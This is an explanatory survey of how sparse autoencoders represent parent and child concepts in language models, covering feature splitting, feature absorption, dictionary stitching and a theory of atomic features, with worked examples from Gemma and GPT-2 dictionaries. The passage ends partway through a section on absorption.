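# Parent and child features in sparse autoencoders: feature splitting, feature absorption and hierarchical dictionaries

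## Sparse autoencoders and hierarchical concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of those directions match concepts people can name, such as punctuation marks or female first names. This has made SAEs a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

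Some concepts are instances of more general ones. For example, a comma is a punctuation mark, and "short" is one of many words that start with S. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often represent these hierarchies badly. As a dictionary grows, a general concept may break up into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The dictionary may instead keep an entry for the general concept that does not activate on some of its instances, which they call feature absorption. Both distortions occur because SAEs are trained to use few directions at a time.

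### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for every token. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,048 entries. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

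According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of its activation vectors. When a text is about an animal, the activation vector has a large component along the "animal" direction, and adding more of that direction makes animal words more likely in the output. The hypothesis is informal. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) noted that the field had no agreed definition of a "feature" and settled for a property of the input that most people would recognize. SAE researchers use the word more narrowly, for a concept that the model represents as a direction in its activations if the hypothesis holds.

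A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks can learn to represent more features than their space has dimensions when each feature is rarely present. The features' directions are then nearly but not exactly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature picks up a little of every other feature present. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this interference as distortion that networks incur in exchange for capacity. Superposition also makes single neurons respond to many unrelated things, so inspecting neurons one at a time explains little.

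Superposition is useful only if few features are present at once, which also suggests how to undo it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that if every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, then one can look for a set of directions from which a few at a time suffice to rebuild any activation. Mathematicians already knew this problem as sparse dictionary learning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, they extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

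### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector a and passes it through two steps:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first multiplies a by a matrix W_enc, adds a vector of offsets b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. This produces f, a long list of non-negative numbers. Each position in the list is a *latent*, and a latent fires on an input when its number is above zero. The decoder then turns f back into an approximation â of the original vector. It adds up one direction per firing latent, each multiplied by that latent's number, plus a constant offset b_dec.

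Each latent therefore has two directions. The encoder direction, its row in W_enc, determines when the latent fires. The decoder direction, its column in W_dec, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The equations don't require the two directions to match, and absorption depends on this. A latent can fire on one set of inputs and add something broader or narrower to the reconstruction.

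A feature is part of the language model, if it exists at all, and a latent is part of the SAE. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one feature, but they have to check whether it does. This is the most important question for hierarchies, and it is easy to overlook because the literature often calls latents "features" too.

An SAE's *width* is the number of latents in its dictionary. Its *L0* is the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, includes one with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so about one latent in 280 fires on a typical token. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a much wider SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations from GPT-4.

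Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

‖a − â‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of that penalty. For a dictionary of fixed size, lowering one term tends to raise the other, since reconstructing a vector more accurately generally requires more active latents.

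### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The most direct penalty would be a count of the firing latents, but a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent, the standard training method, needs a slope. Bricken and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the latents' values, the L1 norm, and used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The L1 norm has a slope, but it penalizes large values as well as numerous ones, so the trained SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. Researchers call this shrinkage. The L1 penalty can also fall without fewer latents firing, because halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

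Gao and colleagues did away with the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets all the others to zero, so the designer chooses L0 outright. Training then minimizes reconstruction error, plus a small extra term meant to revive "dead" latents that have stopped firing. (Without such countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some of their SAEs were dead.)

A fixed k gives every token the same number of active latents, even though some tokens carry much more information than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so the average stays at k but a single input can use more or fewer. In their experiments, some inputs activated one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so a token's code does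 not depend on the other inputs.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each latent its own threshold, setting values below the threshold to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. To make a latent ignore anything under 0.5, a plain ReLU has to subtract 0.5 from every value, which turns a true reading of 0.8 into 0.3, whereas JumpReLU keeps the 0.8. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also directly penalize the number of latents that fire. This count has no useful slope for training, but the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly as a threshold moves, so they estimate that change from the inputs whose values fall close to the threshold. The drawback is that L0 can't be chosen in advance, so reaching a particular value means training several SAEs with different settings of λ.

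These designs differ in how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, but all are trained to reconstruct the input from few latents, and none has a term in its training objective for whether one concept includes another. Better reconstruction at a given L0 also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a separate latent to every possible activation, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

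### Parent and child features

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, define hierarchy by implication. A feature is the *child* of another, its *parent*, if the parent is present whenever the child is. In their main example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", because the token "short" always starts with S. The reverse doesn't hold, because "snake" and "silver" also start with S. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries to keep general concepts intact. They use "punctuation mark" as an example of a parent and "comma" as its child.

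By definition, a parent is present at least as often as any of its children. A child can have several parents, since "short" is both a five-letter word and a word that starts with S. The relation is also transitive, since an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, so an owl is an animal.

First letters are a good test case for studying features in a language model. The model receives "short" as a single token, not as five letters, so it has to learn the first letter during training. Researchers can also label every token in the vocabulary by its first letter without dispute, which they can do for few semantic concepts.

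The definition concerns features. If a dictionary's latents matched it, two of them would fire on the token "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. Researchers use three methods to test whether real SAEs behave this way.

### Probes and ablation

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about the first letters of words, recorded the residual stream at the word in question, and trained probes on 80% of the data, keeping the rest for testing. The weights of a trained probe form a vector, the *probe direction*, which estimates the direction that represents the concept in the model's activations. The quality of the labelled examples limits the quality of this estimate. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe for politicians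 may instead detect people in general if the counterexamples are all random tokens.

The same kind of label can be used to score a latent as a classifier. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Gurnee and colleagues, who worked with neurons, read high precision with low recall as a possible sign that a feature is more specific than its label, such as a feature for French nouns labeled as French. In SAE latents, absorption can also cause this pattern.

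A *k-sparse probe* may use only k neurons or latents. Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a new probe on those alone. With k = 1, the method finds the latent that best tracks a concept. If the probe's score jumps when k goes from 1 to 2, the dictionary has probably split the concept between two latents.

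Probes reveal what information an activation contains, but a model may contain information that it never uses. *Ablation* tests whether the model uses it. The experimenter inserts the SAE into the model, sets one latent to zero, and measures how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues measure the model's score for the correct first letter minus its average score for the 25 wrong ones. No SAE reconstructs activations perfectly, so inserting one would itself change the model's outputs. Experimenters usually correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, computes the error on the original input and holds it fixed, so that the outputs stay the same until the experimenters intervene on a latent.

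### The geometry of parents and children

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proved that, in an idealized model, a parent concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. They found that this nearly holds in Gemma 2B. The vector for "mammal", for example, would then be the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows the concept.

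The proof rests on the idea that pushing a model towards "animal" should not change the relative odds of "mammal" and "bird". If it did, the direction would represent a mixture of concepts. If p is the parent's vector, c is the child's, and p is perpendicular to c − p, then the cosine of the angle between p and c equals the length of p divided by the length of c. This is well above zero unless the child's vector is much longer than the parent's, so the parent and child directions overlap. Park and colleagues warn that such directions may be hard for SAEs to separate. They suggest representing "mammal" by the mammal vector minus the animal vector, so that "animal" would have its own direction.

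They tested this on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. The cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero. Almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions, so they repeated the measurement with randomly chosen parents, and the cosines were far from zero. They also shuffled the vectors among the words. At first the cosines stayed close to zero even after shuffling, because every mammal word is also an animal word and the two estimates shared data. When they estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, the cosines stayed close to zero only for the real vectors.

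How much this reveals about the model is open to dispute. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including places where it should not. The 70% test answers part of that objection. Nava and Wyart (2026) raise a different one in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They constructed word vectors from a formula in which words co-occur less often the farther apart they are in WordNet, and the same near-orthogonality appeared. The pattern may therefore be real even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchy.

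Park and colleagues take their vectors from the final step of the model, which converts its internal state into next-token probabilities, and they apply a rescaling that works only there. But researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers, whose geometry Park and colleagues call an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which studies those layers, adds that the original method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it can't handle Babe Ruth as an instance of a baseball player. Several SAE designs assume the geometry anyway. Others draw on this line of work more loosely. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026), a dictionary with explicit parent–child links, cites it as evidence that language models organize concepts hierarchically.

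## Feature splitting as dictionaries grow

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on their one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

It wasn't obvious at first why the original latent had split into three. One of the new latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit latent also made another digit less likely to come next, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The third responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This helped Bricken and colleagues work out that it fired on base64 strings that encode readable text. Together, the three seemed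 to cover the original latent's inputs.

Latents for common words split by context. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The 16,384-latent dictionary had a separate one for "the" in machine learning text, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the". These latents differ in which words they make more likely as well as in when they fire, so the finer distinctions are probably ones the model uses, not just artifacts of the dictionary.

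Bricken and colleagues linked latents that fired on similar inputs in dictionaries of different widths, and found that latents at one width both split and merged to form those at the next. The dictionaries therefore don't line up into a clean tree of concepts, in which each wider dictionary would only add a level of branches to the one before.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would form tight clusters, because similar concepts call for similar predictions and so have similar directions. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with one less specific latent. If so, a small dictionary summarizes a large one, and choosing the "correct" number of latents matters less than it seems. Alternatively, the narrow latents in a wide dictionary may be combinations of simpler features that the SAE learned only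 because they make its code sparser.

### Detecting a split with probes

Chanin and colleagues found a simple example in Gemma Scope. A layer 0 dictionary with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 105 has two latents aligned with the probe direction for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an upper-case "L".

To count such cases, they used k-sparse probes on each letter, raising k from 1 to 15. If adding one more latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. The score jumped between k = 1 and k = 2 for "L" but stayed about the same for "N". They chose 0.03 by inspecting cases like these, where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

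Suppose a latent fires only on words that start with L and catches 94% of them. Its F1 score is about 0.97, so a second latent that catches the rest raises the score by about 0.03, which is roughly the threshold. The test therefore detects a second latent only if it covers a noticeable share of the concept. A latent that takes over a single word, such as "short", would usually cover too little to be detected.

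Splitting a "starts with L" latent into upper-case and lower-case latents does little harm. Both are easy to find, and a researcher who wants to know whether a word starts with L can check whether either one fires. The distinction between cases is even useful for some purposes. Splits are harder to work with when they produce more latents. If a dictionary has a hundred specialized latents for "the", a researcher who wants a general one has to find and combine them all, and may not know when the list is complete.

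Absorption is more troublesome than ordinary splitting because the general latent still fires on most instances of its concept, so researchers can easily overlook the few it misses. Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a problematic variant of splitting.

They also found that splitting was more frequent in dictionaries with a lower L0. Width is therefore not the only cause.

### Stitching dictionaries together

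Probes can detect splits only in concepts that a researcher thought to label. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared whole dictionaries instead, to find out how much of a wide dictionary is new and how much repeats a narrow one in finer detail. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

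Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, relies on an SAE's reconstruction being a sum with one term per active latent. They add a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow dictionary's sum and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel* latent. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already represented that information and the sum now counts it twice, so they call it a *reconstruction* latent.

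Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they classified latents by decoder direction. A latent counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrow dictionary. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they found that 0.4 worked better. In their second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. An earlier write-up, Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives a typical share of about 35%.

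The rule is better at identifying novel latents than duplicates. When Bussmann and Leask added the latents one at a time, 628 of the 657 classed as novel reduced the error, but so did 281 of the 879 classed as duplicates, which should have increased it. They acknowledge that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Even between dictionaries of the same width, Leask and colleagues found matches for only 94% of the latents, so about 6% looked new without any increase in width.

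Still, some latents in the larger dictionary clearly capture something the smaller one missed. The 1,536-latent dictionary has one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary responds to words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises by twice as much as the larger one's. This counts against the idea that a small dictionary summarizes a large one, because a summary should cover everything, even if less precisely.

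Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller dictionary, but they can replace the latents they resemble. Leask and colleagues linked latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a unit. A typical swap made reconstruction slightly worse but lowered L0. A wide dictionary therefore represents more information, and it also represents the old information with fewer active latents, which is the gain that feature splitting provides.

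The days of the week are an ordinary example of a split. In the discussion of their post, Bussmann and Leask report that the 768-latent dictionary has one weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for individual days. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the day directions. This is expected if each day's direction consists of a shared weekday part and a part specific to that day, since averaging keeps the shared part and mostly cancels the rest.

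### Composition

Some latents in the wider dictionaries each resembled several latents in the narrower one. These latents seem to combine several concepts, which researchers call feature composition, rather than split one.

Leask and colleagues use colored shapes to illustrate how a larger dictionary can learn combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and each shape, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, and need only one. It reconstructs the input equally well with half as many active latents (half the L0), so training favors it, even though color and shape are independent and the model has no separate feature for "blue square".

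A latent for a combination of features is easy to mistake for a child of one of them. For example, a "blue square" latent fires only when blue is present, so it would look like a child of "blue" from firing patterns alone. It is a child only if the language model itself represents blue squares as a concept, which can't be determined from the dictionary.

To check whether latents are made of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues built a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. Its inputs were the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems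 and Californian cities.

Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. So the latents of wide dictionaries seem to be built from directions similar to those in narrow ones.

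"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that latents in wide dictionaries are often not "atomic" (indivisible). The evidence doesn't show that the model has no "Einstein" feature. The meta-SAE, which was trained on the latents' decoder directions, explained only 55% of the variance in those directions, so much of each latent may be specific to it. We would also expect latents to share parts if the hierarchy were real. In the geometry Park and colleagues describe, a child's vector contains its parent's, so a genuine "Einstein" feature would still have "scientist" as a component.

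### Is there a correct width?

Leask and colleagues take these results to mean that no single width produces a complete dictionary of indivisible features. Wider dictionaries include more of the features that narrow ones miss, but some of their extra features are finer or combined versions of features already in the narrow ones.

Leask and colleagues also found no single best width in practical tests. They trained classifiers that could use only one latent on eight tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The effect of width on accuracy varied by task. In another test, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts were unaffected. Wider dictionaries tended to do worse, but not consistently. They advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and no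 very large SAEs.

SAEs of different widths can also be combined. Bussmann and Leask built what they called Frankenstein SAEs by starting with the smallest dictionary and adding only the novel latents from each larger one. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304, but it also used far more latents at a time. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Any SAE reconstructs better if it can use more latents at a time, so it is unclear whether the combined dictionaries are better.

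### A theory in which splitting is temporary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a true set of features exists. They argue that dictionaries pass through a stage of splitting, and that general latents return if the dictionary grows large enough and can use enough latents at once.

They begin with a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model's representation of any input x is

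f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here a₁ to a_M are the directions of M features, and zᵢ(x) is the nonnegative strength of feature i in the input x. At most K features are present in any input. The directions must be different enough that no two combinations of up to K features produce the same vector.

From this, Peng and colleagues prove that no dictionary other than the true features can reproduce every representation exactly with fewer than K active entries. They also prove that any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active entries on some inputs. The proof assumes that the features occur in every combination of K and that their strengths vary freely within each combination.

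The colored shapes don't meet this condition because each input is either blue or not blue, and either square or not square, so one direction can represent both facts together. If the strengths varied independently, a faintly blue, perfectly square input would point in a different direction from a deeply blue, roughly square one, and nine latents used one at a time could no longer reproduce every input. Whether composition is a good strategy for an SAE therefore depends partly on how much feature strengths vary in real models.

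Actual SAEs are too small to hold every feature and reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues cover this case with what they call the recovery principle. Suppose an SAE has m latents, uses K at a time, and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Then it recovers every feature i for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, T(m) is the sum of those shares for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

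They explain the intuition with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from their window every day. That person might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save space in a small vocabulary, but to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more economical, as long as each thing sometimes appears without the other.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width, so a dictionary four times as wide is sure to recover only twice as many. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recover far more than this, and they don't think the bound is tight.

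### From family to compounds to separate features

Parent and child features violate one of the assumptions behind the recovery principle, because a child never appears without its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present at a time. They show that in this case a large enough dictionary has one latent that fires with the parent and a separate latent that fires with each child.

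Their example of pets illustrates what happens when the dictionary is still too small. Every input is either a cat or a dog, so it contains the "pet" direction plus a "cat" or "dog" direction.

With one latent, the dictionary's best choice is a blend of all three directions, weighted towards "pet". This latent fires on every pet, so it looks like a "pet" latent, though it can't distinguish cats from dogs. With two latents, the best choice is one for "pet plus cat" and one for "pet plus dog". Reconstruction is now perfect, but neither latent fires on both animals, so "pet" seems to have disappeared. With three latents, the dictionary can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

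Peng and colleagues call the blends "molecules" and the underlying features "atoms". In the example, a larger dictionary alone isn't enough to recover "pet", because the two-latent dictionary needs one active latent per input and the three-latent dictionary needs two. If the SAE can use only one latent for the animal, its latents will still be molecules however wide it becomes.

The same stages appeared in real SAEs tested on single words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words in each group on which a latent fires.

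| Width | Main part of the latent's direction | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

At a width of 2,048, the general latent misses most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as", and more specific latents cover them. The direction of the "ab" latent at this width also contains a sizable amount of "a", as the theory predicts for a compound. At 131,072 the general latent is back, alongside the specific ones. (Peng and colleagues used the directions in the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true features, so it is no surprise that those directions look pure. The firing rates are the real evidence.)

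This also offers a different explanation for the clusters that Bricken and colleagues saw. Latents for related concepts may point in similar directions because each is a compound containing the same parent. If so, the similarity should fade once the parent has its own latent. The median cosine similarity among the latents for "a" and for two-letter prefixes starting with "a" was 0.14 at a width of about 32,000 and 0.01 at 131,072.

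### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. The training data contained about 90 million texts.

According to the recovery principle, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as predicted, although the pattern was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

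These figures conflict less with the stitching results than they appear to. Leask and colleagues asked how much of a large dictionary is missing from a small one, while Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small dictionary survives in a large one. Both amounts would be high if the larger dictionary kept the smaller one's common features and added rare ones. The two accounts do differ over latents that neither survive nor add information. Leask and colleagues see these latents as a lasting result of training for sparsity.

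Even SAEs of the same width learn partly different latents. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAEs from a different random starting point, 87% of latents matched at a width of 4,096 but only 55% at about 32,000. Nearly half the latents in the wider dictionary therefore depended on the starting point, which makes it hard to regard them all as true features. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees recovery of only the common features.

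Another prediction is that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of datasets, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

The tests on hierarchies used labels from three areas, which were one- and two-letter word prefixes, continents and countries, and the biological classification of species from kingdom down to genus. For each label, the latent and firing threshold that worked best on half the examples were chosen, and the F1 score was computed on the other half. The average score was highest at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000 at every level of all three hierarchies. Parents and children were also increasingly likely to be found together.

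The largest Gemini dictionary yielded 114,762 parent–child pairs, identified from firing patterns alone, including "food" and "potatoes", and "potatoes" and "hash browns". A pair counted only if the parent fired on at least about 70% of the child's inputs. A parent could therefore miss up to about 30% of those inputs, so the count doesn't rule out absorption.

### Do the premises hold?

The theorems' most important premise is that the SAE uses exactly K latents at a time, but nobody knows K for a real model. In the main experiments, k rose with width, from 32 in the four smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest, so the return of the "a" latent could be due to the larger width or the larger k.

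To check this, Peng and colleagues retrained some of the smaller Gemini dictionaries with k fixed at 128. The dip in the middle disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may come mainly from too low a k. This result supports their view that splitting isn't inevitable, but it weakens the claim that general latents vanish and then return as width increases, since they need not vanish when enough latents are active. The result also fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that splits are more frequent at low L0.

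This may make the theory too easy to defend, because any feature splitting in a wide dictionary can be explained by saying that k was too low. Peng and colleagues say this about Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which have up to 34 million latents and still show clusters of related concepts. To test the claim, researchers would need a way to find the right k that doesn't rely on whether splitting has stopped. In simulations where K was known, recovery didn't require k to match K exactly, but setting k far too low made the latents' firing patterns much less stable.

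The richness of the data matters most for parents and children. Suppose a parent is present with strength p and its child with strength c. The same activation can be written in two ways:

p · parent + c · child = (p − c) · parent + c · (parent + child)

If the two strengths are always equal, the first term on the right is zero. An SAE can then leave the parent's latent inactive and use the child's latent to represent both directions without losing accuracy. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. In that case p − c would be negative, which a latent's value can't be, so the SAE can't drop the parent's latent in this way. For a property that is either true or false, like a word's first letter, there is no obvious reason for the strengths to vary like this. The "a" latent recovered anyway, which is encouraging, but this result covers only one type of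 hierarchy in two models.

Results from embedding models may not carry over to the inner layers of a chat model, because an embedding summarizes a whole text, whereas most SAEs for language models read the residual stream one token at a time. In the embedding experiments, no dictionary of any width could reliably detect a city's continent from its name, so Peng and colleagues embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the name alone.

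They name residual streams as the natural next test. The evidence there so far suggests the opposite, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider Gemma Scope dictionaries. But those dictionaries were at most about 65,000 latents wide, and their L0 may be too low for the theory to apply.

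## Feature absorption: a general latent with gaps

Absorption involves at least two latents. A general latent represents a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and another latent represents one of its children, such as "short". Absorption occurs when the general latent doesn't fire on inputs that contain the child, and the child's latent supplies the parent's direction instead. This leaves a gap in the general latent without making the reconstruction worse.

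The table compares the dictionary that researchers hope for with one in which absorption has occurred.

| Dictionary | Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | "starts with S" | every word that starts with S | the "starts with S" direction |
| Intended | "short" | "short" | the "short" direction |
| With absorption | "starts with S" | every word that starts with S except "short" | the "starts with S" direction |
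| With absorption | "short" | "short" | the "short" and "starts with S" directions |

On the token "short", the intended dictionary uses two latents and the one with absorption uses only one, but both give the same reconstruction. Training for sparsity therefore favors absorption. In what Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption, the general latent still fires on "short", but only weakly.

Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as an asymmetric form of feature splitting. One latent still appears to represent the general concept, while the latents that fill its gaps appear to represent only particular words.

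Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "feature absorption" differently, to mean that a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction, so that "apple", "banana" and "pear" have no directions separate from "fruit". In that case the dictionary loses the specific concepts, whereas in the sense used here the general concept has gaps.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. Its decoder direction is close to the probe direction for that concept, and it has an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. But in a prompt containing several words that start with S, it fired on all of them except "short". The information is still present, since the probe correctly classifies "short" from the activation and the model can name its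 first letter.

Latent 1085 fires instead on variants of the single word "short", including "SHORT", so a researcher would probably label it "short" and not examine it further. However, its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction. This is much higher than the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in a space with over 2,000 dimensions.

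The similarity between latent 1085's decoder direction and the probe is about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by its decoder direction's component along the probe. Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to "short" as latent 6510 adds to other words.

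To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent in turn. Removing latent 1085 lowered the score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points. Every other latent had an effect well below 0.5 points.

This result alone doesn't prove absorption, because removing the "short" latent also removes other information about the word that the model may need to spell it. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after projecting the probe direction out of latent 1085, so that the ablation removed everything in the latent except its "starts with S" component. The effect disappeared, which means it had depended on removing that component.

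### What the ablations settle

The two experiments show that the model uses the "starts with S" component when it spells "short", and that latent 1085 carries this component in the dictionary. They also suggest that "short" shares a first-letter direction with other S words. If the model stored the first letter of "short" in an unrelated direction, removing the probe component should have had little effect.

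The ablation doesn't show that the model uses the first letter of "short" in ordinary text. The prompts list words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of another word, so the model needs to know that letter. In a sentence about a short walk, the same component could be present without any later layer using it. Whether latent 6510 should fire there depends on whether a latent should track what the model represents or only what it uses, which the ablation doesn't settle.

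An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. By about layer 18, Gemma 2 2B has copied the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. From then on, ablating a latent at the word's position changes little, even if the latent carries the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption also occurs in these later layers, but they can't confirm it by ablation.

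### The name "Lily"

Bussmann and colleagues found absorption of a more meaningful concept in a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained SAEs with widths from 30 to 10,000 and followed related latents from one width to the next.

One latent in the 300-latent dictionary fires on words for girls and women, including "she", "her", "girl", and the names "Lily" and "Sue". The 1,000-latent dictionary has a similar latent, but it doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents. Someone who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name.

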